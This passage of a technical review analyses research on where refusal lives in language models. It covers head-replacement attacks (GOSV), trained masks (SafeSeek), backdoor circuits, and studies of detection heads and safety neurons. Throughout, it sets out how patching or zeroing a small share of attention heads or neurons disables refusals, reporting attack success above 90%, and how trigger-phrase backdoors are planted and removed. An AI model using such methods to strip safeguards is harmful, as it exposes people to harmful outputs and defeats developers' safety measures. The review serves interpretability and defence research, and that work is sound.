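When both probabilities are 0.5, the derivative is −0.125 for each head. Heads unrelated to refusal have a derivative of zero. The search therefore raises the probabilities of A and B together, even though neither has any effect alone.

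This advantage shrinks with more backup heads. If any one of five heads were enough for refusal, the derivative for each would be only about −0.016, an eighth of its size with two heads. A single mask can shift the estimate by up to 0.5 in either direction, so the search would need far more samples to detect so small a derivative.

GOSV also gives each head a separate probability, so it can't represent alternative sets of heads. For example, a model might stop refusing if it loses either heads A and B or heads E and F. The search can settle on one pair largely by chance, and raising the other pair's probabilities then helps little. A low final probability is therefore weak evidence that a head is irrelevant to refusal.

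### Two replacement values and two sets of heads

Chu and colleagues ran the search with two kinds of replacement value. Harmful Patching replaces each chosen head's output with that head's mean output at the last token of harmful instructions, much like the means in function vectors. Zero Ablation replaces the output with zero. The team calls the heads and values found with Harmful Patching "Malicious Injection Vectors" and those found with Zero Ablation "Safety Suppression Vectors".

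The mean outputs come from heads in a model that has just read a harmful instruction, and three of the four models refuse nearly all such instructions. One would expect the means to contain whatever signal leads to refusal, but surprisingly, inserting them stops refusal. The name "Malicious Injection Vectors" implies that they instead carry something that makes the model produce harmful content, and Chu and colleagues describe them as a statistical signature of harmful generation.

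The two searches found largely different heads in all four models. Most heads that were likely to be selected in one search were unlikely to be selected in the other, and the top-ranked heads overlapped little across sets of different sizes. Replacing the activations of either set with the values from its own search was enough to stop most refusals. Chu and colleagues conclude that these models have two separate safety pathways.

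Two sets that each contain a randomly chosen 30% of the heads would share about 30% of their members, so an overlap of that size between the searches' results would be no more than chance predicts. Zhou and colleagues had also found different heads when they flattened attention than when they shrank outputs, so the heads a search finds may depend on how it disables them as much as on how the model is organised.

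### Attack success at 1% and 30% of heads

To see how many heads matter, Chu and colleagues ranked them by selection probability and replaced increasing numbers of them, starting at the top. For most models, replacing about 1% of the heads (about ten in a model with 1,024) raised attack success to 50% or higher. Success rose more gradually in Qwen2.5-7B, which the team takes as a sign that its safety behaviour is spread across more heads.

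Mistral-7B already gave harmful answers to 35.58% of the AdvBench requests before modification, although the paper describes the rise as starting near zero. Its reaching 50% is therefore weaker evidence than the same result in the Llama models, which started below 1%.

Yin and colleagues also found that altering a few heads can have a large effect. They raised attack success on Llama-3-8B from 0% to over 95% by altering eight heads, fewer than 2% of those they analysed. Altering randomly selected heads didn't raise it substantially. They added a chosen signal to the heads' outputs instead of replacing the outputs, which may explain why eight heads were enough.

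In all four models and with both replacement values, GOSV's attack success levelled off once Chu and colleagues had replaced about 30% of the attention heads (about 307 in the models with 1,024 heads and 235 in Qwen2.5-7B). They infer that roughly a third of a model's attention heads encode safety.

The finding supports the claim that replacing heads beyond the top 30% in this order adds little, but it doesn't show that refusal needs all of the top 30%. The ranking comes from one search with a separate probability for each head, and a search designed to find the smallest effective set might find one with far fewer heads. The 1% result also suggests that the heads within the 30% differ greatly in importance.

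Beyond about 30% of the heads, replacement mainly damaged the model. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text and rises sharply when outputs become incoherent, was stable up to that point and then climbed steeply. In some models, attack success fell slightly at the same point, because incoherent answers don't count as harmful.

The team followed one harmful request through these stages in Llama-3.1-8B, using Zero Ablation. The model refused with no heads replaced. With 160 replaced, it said it couldn't help but then gave some of the requested content. It complied fully at 320 and was incoherent at 640. The answer at 160 shows that refusal can fail gradually within a reply, which a measure based only on the first few words would miss.

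### Controls with other values

Replacing a third of a model's heads is such a large intervention that it could stop refusals just by disrupting the model. To test this, Chu and colleagues tried two other replacement values: the heads' mean outputs on harmless instructions, and random numbers with the same mean and spread as the activations on harmful ones. Both raised the attack success rate only slightly above that of the unmodified models, and the team attributes these small gains to general disruption. By contrast, the paper reports success rates above 90% for Harmful Patching and Zero Ablation, although the best result for Qwen2.5-7B on AdvBench was 86.35%.

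The random values are a useful control. They were on the same scale but didn't produce the result, so the size of the inserted numbers doesn't explain it.

Replacing the chosen heads' outputs with their average outputs on harmless requests mostly left the model refusing, while using the averages from harmful requests made it comply. This is harder to explain, because it is close to the opposite of what one would expect if the heads simply detected harm and passed that signal to the rest of the network.

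Unlike these controls, which change the values, Yin and colleagues' random-head control changes the heads, so it is better evidence that the choice of heads matters.

### Comparison with Ships

Chu and colleagues also compared GOSV with Ships. The table gives attack success rates. For each model, the GOSV figure is the higher of the Harmful Patching and Zero Ablation results.

| Model | Requests | Unmodified | Ships | GOSV |
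|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | AdvBench | 0.38% | 33.08% | 92.50% |
| Llama-2-7B | StrongREJECT | 0.32% | 33.87% | 91.05% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 0.96% | 15.19% | 96.35% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | StrongREJECT | 1.60% | 16.61% | 97.44% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AdvBench | 1.73% | 0.00% | 86.35% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | StrongREJECT | 7.67% | 0.64% | 90.42% |
| Mistral-7B | AdvBench | 35.58% | 0.38% | 100.00% |
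| Mistral-7B | StrongREJECT | 29.71% | 8.31% | 99.36% |

StrongREJECT is the fairer test because GOSV's search used some of the AdvBench requests. GOSV did about as well on both, so the heads it found also work on requests the search didn't use.

The paper reports GOSV's StrongREJECT score on Llama-3.1-8B as 97.44% in the comparison with Ships but 92.01% in a separate comparison with other attacks, a difference of 17 of the 313 requests. The other seven GOSV scores are the same in both comparisons. Either score is far above the 16.61% that Ships reached.

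Zhou and colleagues reported a much higher figure for Llama-2-7B, 64%, using a plain query-and-answer layout and a list of refusal phrases to judge the responses. With the official template, they got just over 30%, close to the 33.08% that Chu and colleagues measured. Chu and colleagues' lower figure therefore seems to reflect stricter test conditions more than a poor reproduction of Ships.

In Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, the Ships interventions made harmful answers rarer than in the unmodified models. In Mistral-7B, the rate on AdvBench fell from 35.58% to 0.38%. Chu and colleagues report that Ships impaired the models' normal functioning, and a broken model gives few harmful answers, so the drop doesn't show that the models became safer. Ships may have selected heads that these models need to produce text at all. Zhou and colleagues had tested Ships only on Llama-2 and Vicuna, which share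 a base model.

Chu and colleagues credit GOSV's advantage over Ships to its search over all heads at once. That may be part of the reason, but the methods also differ in other ways. Their scores reward different changes. GOSV replaces the heads' outputs with means or zeros, while the most effective version of Ships flattens their attention. Most importantly, GOSV reaches its highest success rates by replacing hundreds of heads, while Zhou and colleagues usually changed no more than five. When GOSV replaced only about 1% of the heads, its success rate was at least 50% in most models, still above the Ships results but by a smaller margin.

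A better test of the search would change only how heads are chosen and keep the loss, the replacement values and the number of heads the same. Hojel and colleagues' experiments with images come closer to this. In them, the search over sets clearly outperformed individual scores but had a smaller lead over a greedy search. GOSV therefore probably finds combinations of heads that Ships misses, but the comparison between the two methods doesn't show how much of the difference in attack success comes from those combinations.

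### Limits of the study

Chu and colleagues point out that their method requires white-box access and that they tested only a few open models, on English instructions. They leave open whether the results hold for larger proprietary models, other languages and other kinds of safety behaviour. They did not develop a defence. All four models have between 7 and 8 billion parameters and date from 2023 or 2024, so the 30% plateau may not appear in newer models. GOSV searches only attention heads, so it can't detect any part that MLPs play in refusal.

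## Finding safety circuits with masks trained by gradient descent

GOSV has to compare the losses of many random masks to determine whether a single head matters. It is quicker to let a mask's entries vary smoothly. One backward pass through the network, the calculation developers use to train a model's weights, then gives the slope of the loss for every entry at once. *SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to search for safety circuits. Its masks cover neurons as well as attention heads, and a penalty on size favours small circuits.

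### Earlier work on trained masks

Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, used masks to find out what BERT, an early language model, had learned about grammar. They left the model's weights unchanged and trained a mask to select which weights, neurons or layers to keep, with a penalty for each one kept. If what remained could do a task such as labelling parts of speech, they took this as evidence that BERT already had the ability.

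Mask training is so flexible that it might build the ability out of unrelated parts instead of finding a circuit that already exists. To check, the team also trained masks on a copy of BERT with most of the weights reset to random values. In identifying which words in a sentence depend on which, accuracy was 86.9% with the trained model and 54.3% with the random one. The gap was much smaller for parts of speech, 93.4% against 87.5%, probably because the random copy kept BERT's word vectors.

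Later researchers adapted the method to circuits. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* dropped the grammar classifier and compared the masked model's predictions with the full model's. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) put masks on the connections between components. In CodeLlama-13B, a code-writing model, it found circuits that used 0.04% of the connections and matched the full model on a logic task. Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe (2025) compared methods directly in *MIB*, an interpretability benchmark, and found that trained masks were among the best ways to locate circuits.

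The closest forerunner of SafeSeek is DiscoGP, which a different team introduced in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2024). DiscoGP used the same formula for its masks and also trained the rest of the model to fail at the task once the circuit was gone. *Circuit Discovery Helps To Detect LLM Jailbreaking* (Mehrbod, Knyazev and colleagues) used an earlier kind of trained mask to look for the circuits in Llama-2-7B-chat that produce compliant answers to jailbreaks.

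### The objective

SafeSeek gives each unit u, which can be a head or a neuron, an adjustable number z_u. The logistic function turns this into a mask value between 0 and 1, m_u = σ(z_u). In GOSV, a mask entry of 1 means that the search replaces the head, but here it means that the search keeps the unit. The basic objective is to minimise

L = D(P_full ‖ P_masked) + λ Σ m_u

The first term, the faithfulness loss, is the KL divergence between the predictions of the full model and those of the masked one. Ships uses the same measure. The second term is the sum of the mask values, weighted by λ, which sets the penalty for keeping a unit. With λ at zero, keeping the whole model would bring the loss to zero. With a higher λ, dropping a unit lowers the loss if its removal barely changes the predictions.

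If the search multiplied each unit's output by m_u directly, it might settle on a model in which thousands of units run at 30% strength. That isn't a circuit, and rounding the values afterwards could change the model's behaviour. Yu and colleagues therefore apply a threshold during training:

m̂_u = 1 if m_u > 0.5, and 0 otherwise

Each unit is then fully on or fully off. But a small change in z_u usually doesn't change m̂_u, so the gradient of the loss with respect to z_u is zero and gradient descent can't update z_u.

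### The straight-through estimator

The solution is to use the threshold in the forward pass and ignore it in the backward pass. The search replaces the mask value with

m_u + sg(m̂_u − m_u)

where sg tells the backward pass to treat what is in the brackets as a constant. Going forwards, m_u cancels and leaves the hard value m̂_u. Going backwards, only the first m_u counts, and it has a smooth slope.

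Suppose a unit's output is the number 2, its z is 0.2 and λ is 1. The table shows two updates with a step size of 1, using invented slopes for the faithfulness loss.

| Step | First pass | Second pass |
|---|---|---|
| z | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| m = σ(z) | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Hard mask m̂ | 1 | 0 |
| Output passed on, 2 × m̂ | 2 | 0 |
| Slope of the faithfulness loss for that output | 0.3 | −3 |
| Slope for the mask, 2 × the line above + λ | 1.6 | −5 |
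| Slope for z, m(1 − m) × the line above | 0.40 | −1.24 |
| New z | −0.20 | 1.04 |

In the first pass, keeping the unit slightly worsens the predictions and adds a penalty of λ, so z falls below zero and the unit switches off. In the second pass, the predictions are much worse without the unit, so z rises again. The unit can return because the model still computes the unit's output before multiplying it by zero. A greedy search that deletes components permanently can't correct such a mistake.

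The estimator comes from a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013) calls it clearly biased. Its gradients have the right sign with a single layer of on-off units, but may not with more layers. This limitation applies to SafeSeek, which puts masks throughout the network.

Training masks by gradient descent can also miss redundant heads. In the earlier example of a model that refuses if either head A or head B is active, slightly weakening one head changes nothing while the other is active. The gradient is therefore zero for both heads, and the backward pass doesn't show that removing both would stop the refusal. GOSV's random masks, by contrast, sometimes remove both. The limit that Chen and colleagues proved for such pairs also applies to trained masks.

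### Paired masks

Yu and colleagues study refusal by training two masks at the same time. The first defines a small circuit that should refuse harmful requests when the rest of the model outputs zeros. The second defines a large remainder that should no longer refuse them. The size penalty favours keeping few units in the first mask and many in the second. A further term penalises the product of each unit's two mask values, which discourages overlap between the circuit and the remainder.

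The small circuit and the set of units missing from the large remainder are different, although the paper uses the same symbol for both. In Llama-3.1-8B, the small circuit has 0.32% of the heads and 1.38% of the neurons, while the large remainder lacks 3.03% of the heads and 0.79% of the neurons. At least 89% of the removed heads are therefore not in the small circuit.

Redundancy can produce such a difference. If either component A or component B is enough for refusal, a circuit needs only one of them to refuse, but both must be removed to stop refusal. If refusal needs both, the circuit must contain both, but removing one is enough to stop it. DiscoGP avoids this ambiguity by training a single mask and testing both the circuit and its exact complement. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) also tests one set both ways, in small models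 trained to have mostly zero weights. Keeping only the circuit preserves the behaviour, and deleting it severely damages the behaviour.

### Attack success after removal

In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the 3.03% of heads (31 of 1,024) and 0.79% of neurons raised attack success from 0.8% to 96.9% on requests from the dataset used to train the masks. On AgentHarm, a separate set of harmful tasks for AI agents, success rose from 7.9% to 81.5%. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell by 5.5 points, from 69.7% to 64.2%. In Qwen3-8B, attack success rose from 0.3% to 99.2% on the mask-training dataset and from 6.3% to 94.2% on AgentHarm, while MMLU fell by only 2.2 points.

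The AgentHarm result is good evidence that the removed units matter beyond the training data, but weaker evidence that they are the units that normally produce refusals. In *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) also train masks on heads and neurons together. They warn that a search that replaces outputs with zeros may create a new solution instead of revealing the existing mechanism, so they insert activations from a slightly altered prompt. SafeSeek uses zeros, and Yu and colleagues report no control like the random network of Cao and colleagues.

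The team also varied which units the masks covered in Llama-3.1-8B.

| Units that the masks cover | Heads removed | Neurons removed | Attack success, same dataset | Attack success, AgentHarm | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unmodified) | 0 | 0 | 0.8% | 7.9% | 69.7% |
| Heads and neurons | 3.03% | 0.79% | 96.9% | 81.5% | 64.2% |
| Heads alone | 8.89% | – | 60.2% | 60.0% | 59.3% |
| Neurons alone | – | 0.32% | 96.1% | 96.6% | 64.2% |
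| Heads and neurons, no estimator | 0.20% | 2.72% | 21.1% | 12.5% | 57.2% |

Removing only neurons worked as well as removing both neurons and heads on the first test and better on AgentHarm, with the same loss of general knowledge. Removing only heads did worse on every measure, even though the search removed 91 of them.

Yu and colleagues count any output of a weight matrix as a neuron, so their neurons-alone search also covers neurons inside the attention sublayers. The comparison therefore doesn't show that refusal sits in the MLPs, and it reveals more about the size of the units than about their location. A whole head may do several jobs, and a search over neurons can remove one part of it and leave the rest. The team also weighted the penalties differently in each search, so the percentages removed are only roughly comparable.

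*Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) independently supports the importance of a few neurons. It ablated 0.1% of the MLP activations in the same Llama model, and refusals of 100 harmful requests fell from 90% to 34%. In Qwen2.5-7B they fell from 87% to 2%. However, when a language model graded the answers with the StrongREJECT rubric, scores rose by an average of only 6% in the Llama models and 31% in the Qwen models. Apparently, many of the answers that were no longer refusals weren't very harmful.

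Without the straight-through estimator, SafeSeek's search removed more neurons, did more damage and stopped few refusals. Yu and colleagues conclude that the estimator is necessary, which holds for their set-up, but Bhaskar and colleagues found working circuits without it. They used a random function that pushes most mask values to exactly 0 or 1 and applied a threshold only at the end. The failure probably comes from using a plain logistic mask and rounding it late.

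### Whether the small circuit refuses harmless requests

The small circuit of about three heads and 1.38% of neurons had an attack success rate of 0.0% on both sets of harmful requests. Yu and colleagues say it "fully executes the aligned safety barriers" and is sufficient for safe behaviour.

Attack success counts only harmful answers, so a network that answered every prompt with the same apology or with gibberish would also score 0.0%. Testing whether the circuit answers harmless requests would distinguish a working safety mechanism from such a network, but the paper doesn't report this test. The stated goal for the circuit also covers only harmful requests, so it doesn't penalize the circuit for refusing harmless ones.

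Another reason for doubt is that Yu and colleagues scored the answers with Llama Guard 3, a type of classifier called a guard model. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) found that guard models can change a correct verdict of "harmful" to "unharmful" when researchers insert a refusal phrase at the start of the answer. A circuit that produces little besides refusal phrases would score well with such a classifier.

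So the experiment shows that a very small part of the model can avoid giving harmful answers, perhaps by refusing everything. It doesn't show that this part can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, which a complete safety mechanism has to do.

Even a circuit that passed this test might be one of many. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained masks on GPT-2 to find a circuit for completing the sentence about Mary and John. They then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing connections from the first circuit. Both circuits chose the right name every time, but they shared only 96 of the 2,351 connections that appear in either (4.1%). The team didn't study refusal, but its result is a reason to think that the safety circuit SafeSeek finds may not be the only one.

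### Backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a model and can set off with a trigger in the prompt. Yu and colleagues trained three kinds of backdoor into their models, then searched for the neurons responsible. Attack success here is the share of triggered prompts that set off the hidden behaviour.

In the first kind, a trigger phrase made Llama-3.1-8B refuse any request. Removing 0.42% of the neurons cut attack success from 100% to 0.0% on the kind of prompts used in training and to 0.4% on unfamiliar ones. The model also answered triggered prompts normally again. The overlap in wording between its answers and reference answers rose from 2.9% to 52.7%, close to the 50.1% from before the backdoor was added, and its MMLU score fell by only 1.6 points.

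This second measurement matters because a backdoor attack also fails when the model is broken. When the team left out the straight-through estimator, attack success was 0.0% on both sets of prompts, but the model scored zero on a maths test and 25.9% on MMLU, where guessing gives about 25%.

Removal worked less well on a backdoor in which a poetic writing style made the model misclassify news articles. In Llama-3.1-8B, attack success fell from 100% to 15.2% on familiar data and 30.1% on unfamiliar data.

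The search for a small circuit was more convincing here than for refusal. With only 1.7% of Llama's neurons, the circuit produced the hidden behaviour on every triggered prompt and almost never on clean ones. Yu and colleagues included the distinction between triggered and clean prompts in the training objective and tested it. They did not do this kind of training and testing for the safety circuit.

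They also conclude that the backdoor circuit is "orthogonal to normal abilities", because it shares only 1.70% of the model's neurons with the cleaned model. But the whole circuit contains only 1.7% of the neurons, so nearly all of it remains in the cleaned model. Removing the 0.42% must have disabled the backdoor mostly by taking out other neurons it depends on.

### Fine-tuning only the circuit

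Fine-tuning a model to be more helpful can weaken its refusals. Yu and colleagues propose Safety Circuit Tuning, which updates only the parameters in the circuit. They compare it with LoRA, a common method that trains small matrices added to the model. The table gives the share of AdvBench requests that got a harmless answer.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After Safety Circuit Tuning |
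|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.5% | 89.8% | 93.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100.0% | 97.6% | 99.2% |

These figures come from the appendix, and the main text gives slightly different ones for Llama (95.0%, 89.3% and 94.0%). The abstract and introduction report "96.5% safety retention", a number that appears in neither set of results. It equals the average of 93.8% and 99.2%, so it seems to be an average rate of harmless answers. Each model retained a higher share of its original safety, about 99%.

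In the abstract, the team also says it excluded the circuit from fine-tuning, but in the body it says it trained only the circuit. If the body is right, the result is surprising, because changing the parameters responsible for safety should be the riskiest choice. A simpler explanation is that changing a small number of parameters does little harm, whichever ones they are. Training a random set of the same size would test this, but the paper doesn't include that comparison.

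The method also removed backdoors. Training on clean data reduced the attack success rate in Llama-3.1-8B from 100% to 0.0% while leaving 98% of the parameters unchanged. LoRA did equally well, so the method's advantage is that it trains fewer parameters.

*SafeEvo* (2026) applies circuit tuning to a model that has not yet had safety training. It uses neuron masks to extract a refusal circuit, then trains only that circuit to make the model safe. Its hypothesis is that such models already contain separable components for refusal. Extracting a circuit that refuses doesn't by itself confirm this, because the mask search might have assembled the circuit from parts with other functions.

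## How much of the network carries refusal, and which parts

Estimates of how much of a network is involved in refusal vary widely. GOSV attributes refusal to about 30% of a model's attention heads, while SafeSeek stopped most refusals in Llama-3.1-8B by removing 3.03% of the heads and 0.79% of the neurons. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues, 2026) traces the refusal direction to 28–48% of the attention and MLP sublayers in the first part of the network. *From Detection to Refusal* (Chu, Sun and Weng, 2026, a different team from GOSV's) works with the top few percent of heads and neurons. The table compares what each study counts and does.

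| Study | What it counts | What it does to them | What limits the size | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sahara | Heads | Flattens their attention | A number set in advance | Usually up to 5 heads (0.5% of 1,024) |
| GOSV | Heads | Replaces outputs with means or zeros | No penalty; success stops rising | About 30% |
| SafeSeek | Heads and neurons | Replaces outputs with zeros | A penalty on each unit removed | 3.03% of heads, 0.79% of neurons |
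| Siu and colleagues | Whole sublayers before a middle layer | Removes the refusal direction from outputs | No penalty; stops when further cuts cost too much success | 28–48% |
| Chu, Sun and Weng | Heads and neurons | Zeros or amplifies outputs | A percentage set in advance | 3% of heads for each role, 1% of neurons |

### Why the percentages differ

Part of the gap arises because studies count different units. Suppose 16 of a model's 1,024 heads matter for refusal, each in a different one of its 32 layers. A study that counts heads would report 1.6%, while one that counts whole attention sublayers would report 50%. Siu and colleagues also divide by a smaller total, counting only the sublayers before the layer where they measure the direction. Their sets make up between an eighth and a quarter of all the sublayers in the four models.

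GOSV and SafeSeek both count attention heads and both tested Llama-3.1-8B, so a difference in units can't explain why their results differ. SafeSeek could also remove neurons, which reduces the need to remove heads. When its search was restricted to heads, it removed almost three times as many heads as when it could remove both.

Most of the remaining gap probably comes from where each method stops. GOSV has no penalty on size, so its 30% can include heads that add very little. In most of the models it tested, about 1% of the heads already had much of the effect. SafeSeek removes another head only if the gain outweighs the penalty. The two figures are compatible if a few percent of the heads have most of the effect and many others contribute a little. The studies used different requests and judges, so we can't say how much each choice contributes to the gap.

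The kind of intervention matters too. Siu and colleagues remove only the refusal direction from a sublayer's output, without zeroing anything. Later sublayers may still detect harm from what remains and write the direction again, so stopping refusals this way probably requires changing more of the network.

None of these methods is guaranteed to find the smallest set that stops refusals, so each figure is at best an upper limit on the size needed to reach that study's success rate.

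### Removing the direction sublayer by sublayer

The residual stream is a sum of sublayer outputs, so Siu and colleagues could test which sublayers build the refusal direction. For each of four models, they computed the difference in means at every layer and chose the layer where removing it from the residual stream gave the highest attack success. The chosen layers ranged from 13 to 19, near the middle of these networks.

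They then removed the direction from the output of every earlier component separately, and shortened the list by backward elimination:

1. They repeatedly dropped the component that contributed least to lowering harmful prompts' projection onto the direction. They stopped before the set lost more than 5% of this effect.
2. They generated full answers and repeatedly dropped the component whose loss lowered attack success least. They stopped when any further loss would cost more than five percentage points.

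The table shows results on 512 requests that the search hadn't used. "Effect kept" compares attack success with the success achieved by removing the direction from the residual stream at the chosen layer.

| Model | Sublayers selected | Share of earlier components | Effect kept | Attack success using only the excluded components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 13 | 48.1% | 88.3% | 1.6% |
| Phi-4-mini | 11 | 37.9% | 96.5% | 3.3% |
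| Mistral Small 3.2 (24B) | 10 | 28.6% | 100.5% | 17.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 11 | 28.2% | 90.9% | 34.6% |

The last column is a good test of whether the search found the sublayers that matter. It did in Gemma and Phi, where removing the direction from all the other components had almost no effect. In Qwen3-4B, removing it from the other components still gave an attack success rate of 34.6%, so the signal is less concentrated than the 28.2% suggests.

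Backward elimination can find redundant components that a search like Sahara's misses. Suppose either sublayer A or sublayer B is enough for refusal. Backward elimination starts with the direction removed from both, and the model complies. Restoring either sublayer's output makes the model refuse again, so both stay in the set of altered sublayers. Backward elimination has the opposite weakness when refusal needs both sublayers. Altering either one is then enough to make the model comply, so the search keeps only one of them, more or less arbitrarily.

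In 55–73% of the second-stage steps, at least two components were practically tied for removal, so the choice between them was arbitrary. When the team broke ties at random and repeated the search, 8 to 12 sublayers per model appeared in every run and another 3 to 9 appeared in only some, while attack success hardly changed. At the start of the second stage, restoring any single component made almost no difference, so no one sublayer's contribution was enough to bring refusal back. We would expect this if refusal depends on a sum of many contributions.

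The size of the set depends heavily on the stopping rules, which determine how much attack success the researchers require. When Siu and colleagues varied these rules, the set ranged from 20% to 56% of the earlier components. They say that attack success stayed within about five points, but their results show bigger drops under the loosest first-stage rule. In Qwen3-4B, the set shrank from 12 components to 9 and attack success fell from 89.3% to 69.1%.

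### Half of the dimensions

Siu and colleagues also report that refusal is concentrated in about half of the residual stream's dimensions. The refusal direction is a list of thousands of numbers, one for each dimension, and the largest 51–54% of them account for 95% of its squared length. When the researchers kept only these numbers and removed the resulting direction from the selected sublayers, they preserved 86–99% of the original effect.

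The fact that half the dimensions are enough is only weak evidence that refusal is concentrated in certain dimensions. The reduced direction keeps 95% of the original's squared length, which gives it a cosine similarity of √0.95, or about 0.97, with the original. It should therefore work almost as well however the original's entries are distributed. Half is also an ordinary share, since if the entries were random draws from a normal distribution, the largest 55% or so would account for 95% of the squared length.

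As a control, the team rotated the direction at random and kept the same number of its largest entries. The effect fell to between 0.6% and 11.2% of the original. But random rotation produces a different direction, and removing that direction would probably have had little effect on refusal even with every entry kept.

The narrower intervention did have a practical advantage, at least in Phi-4-mini. Removing the reduced direction from the selected sublayers lowered the model's score on the general-knowledge test MMLU by 2.0 points, compared with 22.4 points for removing the whole direction from every earlier sublayer.

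### Removing heads without effect

Negative results from two studies count against the idea that a handful of attention heads produce refusal. Srivastava and Panda zeroed up to 20 heads, chosen by their attention to the system prompt, and Kwon zeroed heads one at a time in a small model. Kwon also found no sign of a compact circuit in a 14-billion-parameter model.

These results don't rule out the larger sets, because neither study searched for heads that together stop refusals. Kwon also didn't test neurons, which were enough on their own in SafeSeek's experiments.

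### Recognising harm and writing refusal

Sublayers may differ in what they do as well as in how much they contribute. Weng and colleagues measured two functions separately in their 18 pairs of base and safety-trained ("instruct") models, which come from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and have 1 to 27 billion parameters.

Their measure of harm recognition is how well a linear classifier can tell harmful from harmless prompts using one sublayer's output. Their measure of refusal writing is how far that output shifts the model towards the words of a refusal. To compute it, they take the residual stream x at some point and convert it directly into token scores z, as if the network ended there. The evidence for refusal is then

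E(x) = log Σ exp(z_r) − log Σ exp(z_c)

where the first sum runs over a list of refusal tokens and the second over a list of compliance tokens. A sublayer's refusal writing is E after its output joins the stream minus E before.

If each list has only one token, E is the difference between two scores. Suppose that on a harmful prompt, "Sorry" scores 2 before an MLP and 5 after it, while "Sure" scores 3 both times. E rises from −1 to 2, so the MLP has written 3 units of refusal. If it writes 0.5 units on harmless prompts, the difference between harmful and harmless prompts is 2.5. Weng and colleagues use this second difference, averaged over prompts, because a sublayer that pushes towards refusal on every prompt isn't responding to harm.

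Averaged over layers, the classifier recognized harmful prompts more accurately from attention outputs than from MLP outputs in all 36 models, and the gap was widest in early layers. Adding an early attention output to the residual stream also made harmful and harmless prompts easier to tell apart there, while adding an MLP output made almost no difference. MLP outputs contain information about harm, but that information may already be in the residual stream that the MLP reads.

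For refusal writing, the order was reversed, and MLPs wrote more in total across all layers than attention did in all 18 instruct models. Safety training raised the MLPs' total in every pair, but attention's in only 12. It also made the MLPs more consistent, cutting their writing against refusal from 78% to 32% of their writing towards it. After training, attention still wrote more against refusal than towards it. The MLPs' larger total doesn't depend much on the choice of words, since they also wrote more than attention in 11 of 12 comparisons across four word lists and three models.

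The MLPs' writing also appeared to move to later layers, though this shift may depend largely on the chat template. The final quarter of the network supplied a median of 23.01% of the MLPs' positive writing in base models and 63.86% in instruct models, but only the instruct models received their chat templates. When both versions of six models received identical text, the final quarter's share was higher in the instruct version in only two. The MLPs' total still rose in all six, so the increase in writing is well supported.

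To test whether the two functions are connected, Weng and colleagues took attention outputs from a run on a harmful prompt and inserted them into a run on a harmless one. Gemma 4 12B then refused 58 of 100 harmless requests instead of 14. When they also reset a few later MLPs to their normal outputs, refusals fell to 16. In Qwen3-8B, refusals rose from 11 to 39, then fell to 14 with the reset. This is good evidence that attention affects refusal through later MLPs in these models. In Qwen3.5-9B, however, inserting the attention outputs left refusals unchanged at 29.

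A further test compared resetting MLPs with resetting attention at the same later layers. In three models, resetting MLPs removed 27–83% of the shift in the refusal measure. Resetting attention removed at most 19%, and in two of the models it made the shift larger. The choice of MLPs mattered more in some models than in others. In Gemma 4 12B, resetting a random set of later MLPs removed 74% of the shift towards refusal, compared with 82% for the selected set. In Qwen3-8B, the random set removed 30% and the selected set 65%. Refusal therefore seems to be spread over many late MLPs in Gemma and more concentrated in Qwen.

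The team also followed six reasoning models from the start of their reasoning to the start of the answer. Harm remained readable throughout, although less clearly in the middle of the reasoning. Refusal writing by MLPs was weak a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, then jumped to a median of 16.76 just before the answer, compared with 13.94 when reasoning was turned off.

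Weng and colleagues take this to mean that the model can keep recognising harm while it delays writing the refusal. That is literally what they measured, but it doesn't show that the decision to refuse comes late. Their measure tracks words that would open a refusal, and such words are unlikely in the middle of a reasoning sentence, whatever the model is going to do. (They also built a defence on the two measures, called Sentinel.)

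### Detection heads, safety neurons and refusal heads

Chu, Sun and Weng attribute different parts of refusal to three kinds of component. They used 51 pairs of nearly identical prompts in which only one is harmful, for instance because it contains "bomb" where the other has "model".

- Detection heads are the heads whose attention, at the last token of the prompt, shifts most strongly to the harmful word.
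- Refusal heads write most strongly along a refusal direction while the model produces its answer. The team computed this direction from the answers to the paired prompts.
- Safety neurons are the MLP neurons that write most strongly along the same direction.

The 3% and 1% in the table above are cut-offs the team chose for these rankings, not measurements of the circuit's size.

Zeroing detection heads reduced what the refusal heads wrote along the direction, and zeroing safety neurons reduced it more. Zeroing random heads barely affected it. To check that the detection heads influence the refusal heads, the team inserted the detection heads' outputs from the harmless prompt into the run on the harmful prompt. In five of six models, this closed 20–35% of the gap between the two prompts in what the refusal heads wrote along the direction, and the reverse swap closed 39–71%. In Llama-3-8B,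 the figures were only 0.7% and 18.2%, so most of the signal in that model must reach the refusal heads in some other way.

The three kinds of component also affect behaviour. When the team zeroed the top 1% of them in Llama-3-8B, the share of safe answers fell from 75% to 2%. In Llama-2-7B, it fell only from 54% to 40%. All these requests carried adversarial suffixes, which had already weakened the models' refusals, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the network a model needs to refuse a request without a suffix.

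The team then strengthened the circuit instead of removing it. They doubled the output weights of the detection and refusal heads and multiplied those of the safety neurons by 1.5, without further training. The table gives the share of safe answers to requests with adversarial suffixes made for the original models, averaged across the six models.

| What the team amplified | Safe answers |
|---|---|
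| Nothing | 42% |
| Detection heads | 66% |
| Refusal heads | 64% |
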